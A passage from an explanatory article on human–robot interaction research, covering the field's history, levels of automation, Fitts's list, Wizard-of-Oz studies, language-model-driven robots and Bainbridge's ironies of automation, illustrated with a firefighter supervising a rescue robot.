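# Human–robot interaction research and human control over autonomous systems

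## How human–robot interaction became a field of research

Researchers in the field of human–robot interaction (HRI) study, design and evaluate robots for use by or with people. These robots include planetary rovers, factory arms, museum guides and a mechanical baby seal for elderly people in care. Much of the research concerns how to divide a job between a person and a robot, and which of them decides what to do when something unexpected happens.

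The definition follows Goodrich and Schultz (2007), whose survey *Human–Robot Interaction* was meant to give a single account of the young field. They hold that interaction requires communication, and that the form of communication depends largely on distance, so they divide the field into remote and proximate interaction. In remote interaction, the person and the robot are in different places and sometimes act at different times; their introduction gives the Mars rovers as the example. In proximate interaction, they are in the same place, as a service robot and the people it serves may be. Social interaction, with the robot as a peer or companion, appeared to them to be proximate.

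The distinction between remote and proximate interaction is useful, but one robot can fit both categories. Maure and Bruno (2025), in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, review robots that help people through social contact, including one through which a caregiver talks with elderly people. The caregiver interacts with it remotely, while the elderly people are near it. Researchers also disagree somewhat about what counts as an interaction. Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as a bounded sequence of actions between at least one human and at least one robot, even if nobody communicates on purpose. By this definition, a pedestrian who steps aside for a delivery robot has interacted with it.

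### The basic terms of control

A rescue robot illustrates the field's vocabulary. In the typical case Goodrich and Schultz describe, a small robot enters a collapsed building that would be unsafe for a human searcher. It carries a video camera, possibly chemical and temperature sensors, and sometimes an arm. Its job is to survey the building quickly and send back where the victims are and how stable the structure is. Suppose the robot runs on tracks, the building is on fire, and a firefighter outside is in charge. She is the operator, the person who directs, supervises or can intervene in what the robot does.

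An operator who drives a robot with a joystick, watching the camera picture and correcting every turn, is using teleoperation, which is direct and continuous control from a distance. If she instead marks a room on a floor plan and the robot finds its own way there, she is exercising supervisory control. She sets the goal, monitors and intervenes, while the robot closes the control loop by measuring where it is, comparing that with where it should be, and adjusting its motors.

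Autonomy is the extent to which a robot can sense, decide and act on a given task without human input. It can vary by task, so our robot may have a lot of autonomy for climbing stairs but none for judging whether a heap of blankets is a person. Engineers have drawn up numbered scales for autonomy, known as levels of automation.

Another set of terms describes the firefighter's position. She is in the loop if the robot needs her approval for each action, so that when it finds a jammed door, it sends her a picture and waits. She is on the loop if she can only watch and veto, so that the robot forces the door unless she stops it. She is out of the loop if she takes no part once the system is running. Designers sometimes choose this last arrangement because they have little alternative. *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (2012), a journal's guest editorial, gives the example of control software for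 distant spacecraft, where a signal's round trip takes too long for anyone on Earth to deal with an urgent problem. The firefighter can also end up out of the loop by accident, if a concrete wall cuts the radio link to the rescue robot and the robot carries on.

Casini, Ducange and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-Centered AI and Autonomy in Robotics* that more robot autonomy does not simply mean less for the person to do. Automation reduces how often the user has to intervene, but the user still interacts with the robot as a supervisor, with more to follow and interpret. Their study maps publications and does not observe operators, so it does not test this argument, but the argument fits the firefighter's case. Once she stops steering, she has to understand what the robot is doing without feeling it through the joystick. We cannot tell from any of these labels whether she still has the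 kind of control that would justify holding her responsible, which lawyers and philosophers discuss as meaningful human control.

### From scattered workshops to a conference

People worked with robots long before anyone studied human–robot interaction as its own subject. The textbook chapter *What Is Human–Robot Interaction* begins its history of robots in 1961, when General Motors installed the first industrial robot, the Unimate, at a plant in New Jersey. People there wondered how they would interact with it, but they worried more about the place robots would take among human workers.

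Goodrich and Schultz date the field's emergence to between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, and list the events in their chapter *Emergence of HRI as a Field*. The earliest regular meeting was RO-MAN, the IEEE symposium on robot and human interactive communication, which began in 1992 and still meets every year. Roboticists dominated it for a long time. Competitions brought in some people from other fields. In 1997 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence ran a contest called "Hors d'Oeuvres Anyone?", in which robots had to serve snacks at the conference reception. Two years later it set a much harder task, in which teams left their robot at the front door of the venue and the robot had to find the registration desk by interacting with people, register, and arrive on time at the right place to give a talk. The organisers chose this task because they expected it to take many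 years to achieve.

Some researchers date the discipline from a workshop in 2001. Robin Murphy and Erika Rogers organised it with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. The organisers brought together people from robotics, psychology and related fields who had been working on similar problems, and asked them to identify the main issues.

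Robots took part in the search of the World Trade Center site after the attack in September 2001, and in 2003 Jennifer Casper and Murphy published a study of how people and robots had worked together there, which Goodrich and Schultz cite in their survey. Rescue work suited the new field unusually well because roboticists had to work directly with the trained rescue personnel who used the robots. Rubble also has no regular structure for a programmer to rely on, so the person and the robot have to exchange a great deal of information. A yearly Rescue Robotics Camp began in 2004, and the RoboCup rescue competition became one of the two contests that Goodrich and Schultz rate as most influential. They also cite a 2004 paper by Jenny Burke and Murphy whose subtitle, "Two heads are better than one", contrasts with claims that a single operator can run a whole fleet.

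Work on assistive and space robots also helped unify the field. Researchers developing assistive robots, such as smart wheelchairs, had to consider how the robots could safely make physical contact with people who might be frail or disabled. Those working on space robots had to consider communication delays and how a robot could work beside an astronaut while a science team on Earth revised the robot's tasks.

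By the mid-2000s, human–robot interaction had the usual signs of a discipline. In July 2004, six experts and about thirty doctoral students spent a week at a summer school in Volterra, Italy, and journals began to publish special issues. The first conference devoted to the subject, the ACM International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, followed in 2006. It has a single track, so attendees from fields as different as psychology and control engineering are offered the same talks. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) date the field's emergence to 2006 in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, which is convenient for a literature search but excludes most of the work that made the conference possible.

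### What the disciplines brought

Robotics brought the machines and the software that runs them. Human factors, the study of how people perform with equipment, brought experience from aviation and air traffic control, where operators had worked with automation for decades. Psychologists brought controlled experiments and questions about perception, trust and emotion. Designers' contribution is harder to write down because, according to the textbook chapter, much of what they know is in the objects they make. One example is Keepon, a robot made of two soft yellow spheres with eyes and a nose, which can do little more than swivel, bend and bob. Studies with it showed that people can engage socially with a robot that doesn't look human. Sociologists and anthropologists asked how a robot's arrival affects a hospital ward or a household.

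The chapter describes three barriers to cooperation between engineers, social scientists and designers. Engineers and scientists publish explicit results, while designers' knowledge stays largely implicit. Scientists want to understand the world as it is, but engineers and designers want to change it. Engineers care mainly about the technology, while scientists and designers care mainly about the person.

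Who could study human–robot interaction depended partly on the robots available. Kismet, an expressive robot head built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1997, existed in one laboratory and needed constant upkeep by students and staff. Laboratories everywhere could buy Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid first sold in 2006, which was affordable, sturdy and easy to program. Paro, the robotic seal, takes almost no technical skill to run, which is partly why anthropologists and health researchers took it up.

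Murphy and Rogers's (2004) editorial, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human–Robot Interaction*, shows how far the fields contributing to HRI had merged by the early 2000s. It presents articles that grew out of the 2001 study and distinguishes three views of a human–robot system. The roboticist wants to build and program robots, the cognitive engineer wants to apply what is known about how people adapt to technology, and the "problem holder" wants the problem solved. HRI was supposed to combine the three. Murphy and Rogers concede that almost every article in the issue took the roboticist's view, and that the needs of the robot dominated even the most human-centred one.

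### Five things a designer can shape

Goodrich and Schultz write from the designer's side, and ask what a designer can actually change. Their chapter *What Defines an HRI Problem* gives five answers:

- the level and behaviour of the robot's autonomy
- the nature of the information exchange
- the structure of the team
- the adaptation, learning and training of both people and robots
- the shape of the task

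Interaction, which they define as the process of working together towards a goal, arises from all five together. For the firefighter, autonomy means whether the robot steers itself. Information exchange covers what reaches her screen and in what form, such as shaky video, a map or a temperature warning. Team structure covers how many people and robots there are and who answers to whom. Training applies to her, and also to the robot if it can learn from her corrections.

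Task-shaping, the last and least obvious item, means working out how people should do the job once the machine is there, and how they really will do it, since a new machine changes the job. For example, a fire crew with a robot may hold its searchers back until the robot has been through the building. Goodrich and Schultz note in *Task-Shaping* that researchers had written little about it compared with the other four, although methods existed, such as formal task analysis and the ethnographic study of people at work.

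A designer can take control away from an operator without changing the robot's autonomy, for example by halving the information on her screen. Yet most arguments about control are about the first item on the list, how autonomous the robot should be. Goodrich and Schultz note that even the robots people call autonomous do work for humans, so some interaction always remains.

### How much the field has grown

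The best recent series of publication counts comes from a systematic review by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models*. They searched the digital library of the ACM, the main American computing society, for papers that mention human–robot interaction or collaboration, then for those that also mention large language models. These models are programs, such as GPT-4, that are trained on huge amounts of text and can interpret and produce ordinary language.

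| Year | HRI papers found | Of these, also matching language-model terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 384 | 1 |
| 2016 | 408 | 2 |
| 2017 | 549 | 0 |
| 2018 | 565 | 1 |
| 2019 | 384 | 1 |
| 2020 | 840 | 5 |
| 2021 | 681 | 7 |
| 2022 | 701 | 21 |
| 2023 | 908 | 108 |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 311 |
| 2025 (to 9 September) | 814 | 268 |

The yearly total roughly tripled between 2015 and 2024. The share that also matched the language-model terms rose from 3% in 2022 to about 26% in 2024. The series does not cover the first nine years after the 2006 conference, and growth since then has been uneven. The total fell back to exactly its 2015 level in 2019, then more than doubled in 2020. That swing may be due as much to what the library indexed as to what researchers were doing.

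Wang and colleagues offer the numbers only as an indication of the trend and say they had not checked the papers for relevance. The counts probably include some irrelevant papers. One paper that matched the language-model search dates from 2015, years before GPT-3 or ChatGPT existed, and "LLM" is also the usual abbreviation for a master's degree in law. For the review itself, the team searched six sources and narrowed about 900 records to 86 studies. Of the 397 articles they read in full, they rejected 83 because the work involved no robot body and 81 because it included no real interaction or no evaluation with users.

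Other counts depend just as heavily on what their compilers chose to include. Thompson and colleagues started from 27,843 papers published between 2012 and 2023, but their five venues include two very large general robotics conferences, so most of those papers are probably not about HRI. Casini and colleagues found 2,564 articles on intelligent autonomous robots from 2000 to 2024, with the steepest growth from 2017. They attribute much of this growth to the general boom in artificial intelligence.

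The counts are evidence that many more people now write about robots and people together, and that since 2023 a large share of them have written about language models. The counts do not show whether the robots improved, whether any were used outside the laboratory, or how much say the people in the studies had.

### What language models changed in giving instructions

Before these models, people mostly had to know the right words to talk to a robot. In the studies that Maure and Bruno reviewed, which run to mid-2023, some robots understood only "yes" and "no", or a handful of commands such as "next", "start" and "stop". More advanced systems analysed whole sentences, but the conversation usually followed a fixed diagram of states with prepared lines for each one. If a user wanted something outside the diagram, a programmer had to add it.

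A language model lets users tell a robot what they want in their own words. In the common arrangement that Wang and colleagues describe, speech recognition first turns the spoken request into text. The system adds a description of the surroundings, either written in advance or generated from the sensors (for example, a vision program reports "door, stairs, person"). The model then turns the request into a sequence of actions the robot can perform, and conventional control software carries them out. Newer systems skip the written description and pass camera images to a model that handles both pictures and text. In both designs, the language model typically plans the actions but does not control the motors directly.

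The firefighter could then tell the robot to check behind the stairs on the second floor and stay out of the kitchen, without needing a menu that lists that order. She could also change the order partway through. A system called LILAC lets users correct a robot arm in plain language while it moves, and each correction changes how the user's controls act on the arm. GenComUI draws the model's plan on a screen so the user can check it before the robot acts. In RobotGPT, the model writes code, and a second program runs it in simulation and fixes errors until the code works.

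Instructions in ordinary language are more convenient than joystick commands but more ambiguous, and the model sometimes fills in the unstated details wrongly. Wang and colleagues list the problems as invented facts, inconsistent reasoning, delay, and a fluency that leads people to trust the robot more than they should. An invention that would only produce bad text in a chatbot may lead a robot to act on it. Instead of specifying the action, the operator now has to check the model's interpretation of her instructions, which she can do only if the system shows her the plan and gives her time to review it.

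Researchers seem to be aware of this, judging by how they set up their robots. Of the 86 studies in the review, 46 used fully autonomous robots, 37 used semi-autonomous ones and 3 used teleoperation. When people stay involved, it is often to guard against conversational breakdowns, unsuitable replies or physical danger. In one of the three teleoperation studies, an experimenter could approve the model's replies before the robot spoke them, which is human-in-the-loop control in the strictest sense. The evidence still comes mostly from controlled settings, with 58 studies including a laboratory experiment and 17 a field deployment.

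### The person behind the robot

Researchers often study robots using the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person, usually the experimenter, controls some or all of the robot while the participant believes that it acts by itself. The name comes from the story's wizard, who turns out to be a man behind a curtain. The method lets researchers test how people would react to abilities that nobody has built yet, and it can save months of engineering on an idea that may turn out to be bad.

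Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, examined 54 Wizard of Oz experiments from 2001 to 2011. The wizard handled speech in 72% of them and non-verbal behaviour in 48%. Almost all the researchers (91%) limited what the wizard could make the robot do, for example to a set of prepared sentences, but only 11% limited what the wizard could recognise. This imbalance is serious because a human wizard can understand a mumbled question that a real robot of the period would have missed, so participants interact with a robot that recognises speech much better than any that existed. Under 4% of researchers reported measuring the wizard's mistakes, and about 5% reported training the wizard beforehand. Riek proposed reporting guidelines in response.

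Maure and Bruno report that some critics go further and argue that a Wizard-of-Oz study contains no human–robot interaction at all, only two humans interacting through a machine. Others object to deceiving the participant and to requiring the wizard to carry out the deception. The first objection seems too strong for questions about appearance or manners, which depend on how people respond to the robot in front of them. It is serious for questions about control, because if a competent human is secretly correcting the robot, the study reveals little about what happens when the robot is wrong and the participant has to notice.

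Maure and Bruno examined how common the hidden operator is now in 70 studies of socially assistive robots, published between January 2019 and July 2023. They recorded who did the sensing and who decided on the actions in each. The robot was fully autonomous in 68.6% of the studies, semi-autonomous in 17.1% and not autonomous in 14.3%. People stood in for the robot where perception is difficult. More than a third of the studies that used hearing relied on a human listener, while none of those that used touch, which mostly meant a tablet screen, needed a person to detect it.

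The headline figure overstates the robots' autonomy, for reasons Maure and Bruno themselves give. Their search required the words "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence", which favours automated systems. A robot that recites a fixed script, whatever the user does, counts as fully autonomous because nobody intervenes during the session. The studies were also short, with 68.6% consisting of a single session and none lasting more than a year. The share of fully autonomous robots was lower among the language-model studies, at 46 of 86, but the two teams used different search and classification methods, so the lower share does not show a move away from autonomy.

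Language models have started to replace the wizard, the hidden human operator. Only 8 of the 86 studies in the 2026 review used the Wizard of Oz method. In one of the others, researchers had GPT-3 speak in the wizard's place so that a human actor's expectations wouldn't influence the experiment. Another team worked with people living with dementia for three years and moved from a hidden operator to a robot that ran on GPT.

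Maure and Bruno judged autonomy by single actions rather than by goals, which affects who counts as being in control. In one study they coded, participants told a household robot to fetch food or clean up, and the robot carried out each step alone. Maure and Bruno classified the robot as fully autonomous. An engineer from the rescue-robot tradition would call the same arrangement supervisory control.

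## Dividing tasks between person and machine in advance

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to the person and which to the machine. The oldest method is to compare what people and machines do well, give each task to whichever does it better, and keep that division fixed. Under this method, the designers of the rescue robot would divide the tasks long before any fire.

### Fitts's list

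The comparison of human and machine strengths comes from air traffic control. In 1950 ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, began planning research for the US Air Navigation Development Board on the human side of a future control system. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) lists six things that people generally do better than machines and five that machines generally do better than people.

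They thought people were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general rule) and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (which includes calculation) and doing many things at once.

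Some of the psychologists' statements rested on measurements. On a dark night, a person can see a match flare 15 miles away. Pilots who came out of a blindfold disoriented took 1.55 seconds on average to start levelling the aircraft by their instruments, and an autopilot would have responded much faster. Other statements were, by the psychologists' own account, little better than informed opinion. They also wrote that nobody could foresee what kinds of machines engineers might build later, and that a designer had to weigh money, training and how many years a person could stand the job. Many controllers told them that fifteen years was a long time to last in the job.

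The list later became known as MABA-MABA. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that the nickname comes from the initials of "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

For the rescue robot, the list divides some of the work sensibly. The robot should carry the weight, hold a steady speed, and monitor the temperature, the gas sensor and the battery at the same time. The firefighter should interpret the scene and improvise if the stairs are missing. But the list would also have her listen for a faint cry, because Fitts and his colleagues rated the human ear above any microphone of their day, even though she is in the street and the microphone is in the building. Comparing abilities leaves out where each party is and what information reaches it.

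Some of the entries are also out of date. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively, but machine learning now consists largely of drawing general rules from examples. A designer who wants to use the list today has to update it first, and probably again before finishing the robot.

### Ten levels between manual and automatic

In its simplest use, Fitts's list assigns each task wholly to the person or the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a ten-level scale that includes arrangements in between. Unlike Fitts's list, the scale came out of work on machines close to robots, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table gives the ten levels in simplified wording.

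| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person has decided; it may then carry out the decision | Decides everything |
| 2 | Works out the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Chooses, and need not follow the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
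| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | **Veto appears:** the action goes ahead unless the person stops it |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then always reports | **Veto disappears:** learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Can ask afterwards |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it decides to | Learns what the computer chooses to report |
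| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Has no assured part |

Up to level 5, nothing happens if the person stays silent. At level 6 her silence counts as consent, and from level 7 the computer acts whether or not she responds. She is therefore in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop from level 7 upwards, even if the computer reliably reports to her.

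Designers of care robots face the same choice between levels 5 and 6. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* contrasts a robot that asks the user to agree to each suggested activity with one that announces each activity and goes ahead unless the user objects. Asking for agreement keeps the user aware and in control but requires more communication. The second robot demands less of the user, but the user may feel that it is taking over.

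A veto at level 6 is useful only if the person has enough time to use it. If the firefighter sees the picture of a jammed door half a second before the robot pushes, the designer can still call the arrangement level 6, but the firefighter is effectively at level 7. Another problem is that the lower levels concern who chooses and who permits, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. It is therefore hard to say that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, or that the numbers measure a single quantity.

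### Four stages in place of a single level

A task such as searching a building has several parts, and the robot may be good at only some of them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

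For the rescue robot, acquiring information means pointing the camera and sampling the air. Analysis means interpreting the readings, for example by marking a warm shape on the map as a possible person. The decision is whether to go towards the shape, call in a crew or search the next room first. Carrying out the decision means driving there over whatever is on the floor.

Suppose a manufacturer offers the fire service two robots. The scout collects information and drives almost without help, but the firefighter decides where it goes. The planner needs a lot of help with its camera, map and driving, but chooses its own search order and seldom reports it. The scores below are invented and extend the ten-point scale to all four stages.

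| Stage | Scout | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 9 | 5 |
| Analysing it | 6 | 5 |
| Selecting a decision | 2 | 9 |
| Carrying it out | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

On average, both robots come out at level 6, where the person has a veto. That is wrong for both of them. The firefighter working with the scout makes the decisions herself, so she doesn't need a veto, and with the planner she has no veto over its decisions. The average hides who makes the decisions, which is the difference that matters most if the robot drives past a room with a child in it and somebody asks who decided that.

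The model also includes a procedure for choosing how much to automate each stage. The designer proposes a degree of automation and first asks how it would affect the person, mainly her mental workload, her skills, whether she stops checking, and her situation awareness, meaning her perception and understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. The designer then considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. A detector that often mistakes radiators for people may still be worth having at the analysis stage, where the firefighter can look at the picture, but it would be a bad basis for letting the robot call off the search by itself.

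Experimental evidence supports keeping the parts of a task separate. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that, in a dynamic control task, performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options together than when either did so alone. When the computer selected among the options, operators had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, although performance improved only slightly. One would not have predicted from a single scale running from less to more automation that the halfway arrangement for generating options would be the worst. The experiment did not involve a robot in a burning building, and not all research on high automation has found the same effect on awareness.

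### Levels for robots

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, adapted the idea to machines that move in the world. They divide a robot's work into sensing, planning and acting, and state for each level whether the human, the robot or both do each part. Their levels run from manual work through teleoperation to full autonomy. In teleoperation, the human plans and the robot helps with sensing and acting. Further up, both plan and the robot acts. At the highest level, the robot does all three.

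In their framework, the designer first asks what task the robot is to do, which parts of it the robot should perform, and to what extent it can perform them in its working environment. The designer then places the robot on the scale and considers how that level will affect the people around it, for instance whether they will trust it or understand what it is doing. Under this method, our tracked robot might have a high level for driving down a clear corridor and a low one when the same corridor is full of smoke.

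This suits robots better than the undersea scale does, but it still places them on a single line. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* criticises the field because, when it has defined autonomy precisely, it has mostly defined it as the amount of human involvement in running the robot. It gives the scale of Beer and colleagues as an example. It argues that researchers cannot settle some empirical questions while they mean different things by autonomy. If people hesitate to approach an autonomous robot, a researcher who equates autonomy with a lack of human control will conclude that they dislike losing control, while one who equates it with a sophisticated mind will conclude, even from the same data, that they find the robot's intelligence threatening.

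A review of hospital robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, recommends reporting autonomy on four dimensions instead of one:

- what the robot can sense, plan or carry out
- what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain
- how far the work can proceed without continuous input
- who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable

The last of these, accountability, has no counterpart in Fitts's list, the four stages or the ten levels, although the ten levels do cover approval and the veto. It is also the only one of the four that can't be determined by inspecting the machine, because it depends on the hospital's rules.

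### A test of Fitts's list with a robot arm

Designers of collaborative robots long followed the list's general principle without testing whether it held for a person and a robot using the same tool at the same time. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Fitts' List Revisited* on an imitation of blending, which is grinding damage off a surface such as an aircraft fan blade. A worker must position the tool correctly and press with the right force, and a robot arm can take over either part.

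The experimenters laid a screen flat under a sheet of plexiglass and displayed black rectangles on it to represent damage. The participant held handlebars on a robot arm that carried a rotary tool. Pressing on a rectangle made it fade, and pressing harder made it fade faster, between limits of 5 and 40 newtons. Pressing where there was no damage, or none left, created new damage in red, which the researchers call overblending. Participants had to clear three rectangles as fast as they could with as little overblending as possible.

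All 26 participants, 22 men and 4 women aged 22 to 42, worked under four conditions. The experimenters varied the order to balance out practice effects. Participants had two minutes to get used to each condition and then did five trials. In one condition, the person both steered and pressed. In another, the person steered while the robot pressed, and in a third, they swapped roles. In the last, the robot did everything while the person watched and had a button to stop it when it strayed off the damage. The experimenters made it stray at fixed points.

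| Measure | Person does both | Person steers, robot presses | Robot steers, person presses | Robot does both, person supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per trial, median (seconds) | 110.0 | 112.9 | 109.3 | 90.7 |
| Overblending, median (points) | 0 | 21 | 12,368 | 5,269 |
| Usefulness of the arrangement, mean (−2 to 2) | 0.18 | 1.04 | −0.01 | 0.66 |
| Frustration, median (0 to 100) | 24 | 29 | 66 | 10 |
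| Person's own autonomy, median (1 to 21) | 20.5 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The mixed arrangement in which the person steered was clearly better than the reverse. It produced significantly less overblending at about the same speed, and participants found it less frustrating and less tiring. Mol and colleagues take this as support for Fitts, since this arrangement gives the human the part that needs dexterity and adaptability and leaves the steady force to the machine.

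The experiment shows a designer which way to divide this task, but not that dividing it improves the result. The researchers acknowledge that neither mixed arrangement beat manual work on time or errors. Letting the robot press did give participants physical relief and a more satisfying job. The supervised robot was fastest because the experimenters had tuned it to work near the limit of what a person can physically do. They also describe it as having the least overblending, but the medians they report are lower for both arrangements in which the person steered, and those differences were not statistically significant.

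Whether the list predicts that the person should steer is also debatable. Guiding a tool over a rectangle whose position the robot already knows is precise, repetitive work, which Fitts and his colleagues would have given to the machine. Mol and colleagues treat positioning as a matter of perception and adaptability, which is reasonable for a real, irregular fan blade. But a designer could have used the list to justify either division beforehand, so the list is a weaker guide than the result suggests.

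Giving up the pressing lowered participants' ratings of their own autonomy by 2 points on the 21-point scale, and giving up the steering lowered them by 14. They seem to have felt in charge when they chose where the tool went, but not when they chose only how hard it pressed. The supervisors felt the least autonomous, although they could stop the robot at any moment. They still rated their arrangement second for usefulness and satisfaction. These ratings come from a short laboratory session and a new questionnaire that the researchers have not fully validated. Supervisors rated the arrangement after five trials, and their ratings might change after months of use.

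### Whether lists and levels help designers

Dekker and Woods (2002) made the best-known attack on the whole approach in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. They argue that lists of this kind assume substitution, meaning that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the job. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They therefore think designers should ask "How do we make them get along together?" instead of who does what.

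The blending experiment illustrates this, although its designers read it as a vindication of Fitts. Participants had nominally the same task, pressing on the tool, whether they or the robot steered it. But pressing while steering is a single fluent movement, whereas pressing on a tool that a robot is moving means reacting to the robot's path, and median frustration rose from 24 to 66 when the robot steered. Something similar would happen to the firefighter if the robot took over the mapping. She would no longer learn the building by driving through it, and she would have the new task of checking the map.

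Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted much of this two years earlier. They wrote that automation changes human activity and can impose new demands for coordination, and they made its effects on people the main test of a design. But they still had designers decide, function by function, how much to automate. Dekker and Woods think that refining this step cannot lead to progress on coordination. The disagreement is sharper than it first looks, because a designer who expects a division of tasks to change the tasks needs a way to predict the change, and neither a list nor a level provides one.

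In 2018, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich raised the related objection that levels do not describe how the parties coordinate. Two robots may stop at a jammed door and wait for approval, which puts both at level 5. One sends a thermal picture, reports that the door is hot and suggests another route. The other shows a box with "yes" and "no". Only the first gives the firefighter enough information to decide, and the scale does not record this difference. They propose analysing how person and machine depend on each other instead.

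David Kaber, who himself works with levels of automation, raised concerns about how useful the framework of stages and levels is in design. Wickens, one of the three people who devised the four-stage model, offered a modest defence in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He accepted that the framework needed repair and argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions could meet some of Kaber's concerns. His argument builds on the idea that more automation improves routine performance but leaves the operator less able to cope when it fails.

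Levels of autonomy are useful in practice when they specify what the user has to do. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, users direct robots in a kitchen using an eye tracker and electrodes that pick up brain signals. At the lowest of three levels, they steer the robot and command each action. At the middle level, they pick a landmark and the robot drives there by itself. At the highest, they only convey what they want, such as a drink. A designer can build an interface from that description and a user can choose from it, which neither could do with only a number such as "level 6". This works because there are few levels, each tied to one system and one set of commands.

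Reviewers can also use the scales to describe different designs in the same terms. Benos, Moysiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, assessed automation separately at the decision and action stages in 32 studies of people working with farm robots. They report that combining humans and robots gave the best results throughout, but simulation was the main method in those studies. Even if the result holds in real fields, it shows that the scales are convenient for sorting existing designs, not whether they helped anyone arrive at a good one.

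Defenders of Fitts's list make roughly this distinction. They regard the list as a theory of automation that explains the allocations designers have already made, and they judge it like any other theory, by whether it is plausible, simple and general. They say it captures the main pattern, in which engineers automate what machines do better, so routine work goes first and people keep diagnosis and planning. They add that the critics' preferred talk of partnership does not help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function, and is hard to prove wrong. They think the list has lasted because it is short, easy to understand and mostly right about what happens.

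It is a fair explanation of why people still cite the list, but it does not defend most of what the critics attacked. Someone designing a new robot cannot learn what to do from a theory of what designers usually do, and Dekker and Woods object specifically to the habit of automating whatever a machine does better. By 1962, Fitts himself thought that he had fallen into a trap in trying to make a list and that the result was somewhat misleading.

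The defenders are more convincing when they say that critics have read the list but not the report around it. *The ironies of human factors* holds that early human engineering set out partly to make people perform as reliably as the machines it compared them to. Yet the foreword to the 1951 report endorses the principle that machines should be made for people, and repeats a reviewer's warning against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour. Fitts and colleagues also foresaw that pilots who depended on the autopilot would lose some of their skill at flying by hand. They doubted that a person could watch an automatic system for hours and then take over competently when it failed, and proposed that machines should generally monitor people. With a capable robot, people usually monitor the machine instead, as the firefighter does once she stops steering.

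## What supervising automation does to the supervisor

Fitts and his colleagues doubted that people could monitor machines well. Three decades later, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why they were right. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and argued that automation gives the supervisor a task that only someone in continuous control could do well.

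### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge starts with designers who think operators are unreliable and try to eliminate them. The designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, even if the leftover tasks don't make a sensible job. The operator then has to monitor the automation and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from automation requires practice, because manual skills fade without use, especially the timing and size of corrections. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few actions. A beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target, and an expert who has only been watching may do the same. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether an odd reading means that the plant is faulty or that the last correction was too large. Operators usually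 have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.

Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. A fire service could face the same problem. The first firefighters to supervise a self-driving rescue robot will have driven older robots with a joystick, but recruits ten years later may never have driven one.

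Supervisors also lack an up-to-date picture of what is going on, a problem researchers call out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing and work out what was likely to happen and how they would respond. Nobody can do that from a glance at the dials, so a supervisor who has to act within seconds must decide with very little information.

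Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

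Automation can also hide the early signs of a fault by compensating for it. If one of the rescue robot's tracks were slowly working loose, the steering software might correct for the slippage, and the firefighter would see a straight line on her map until the track came off.

Finally, a company often installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then gives the operator what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task": checking those decisions. The computer works too fast and weighs too many factors for anyone to follow each step, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule the computer.

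### Complacency and automation bias

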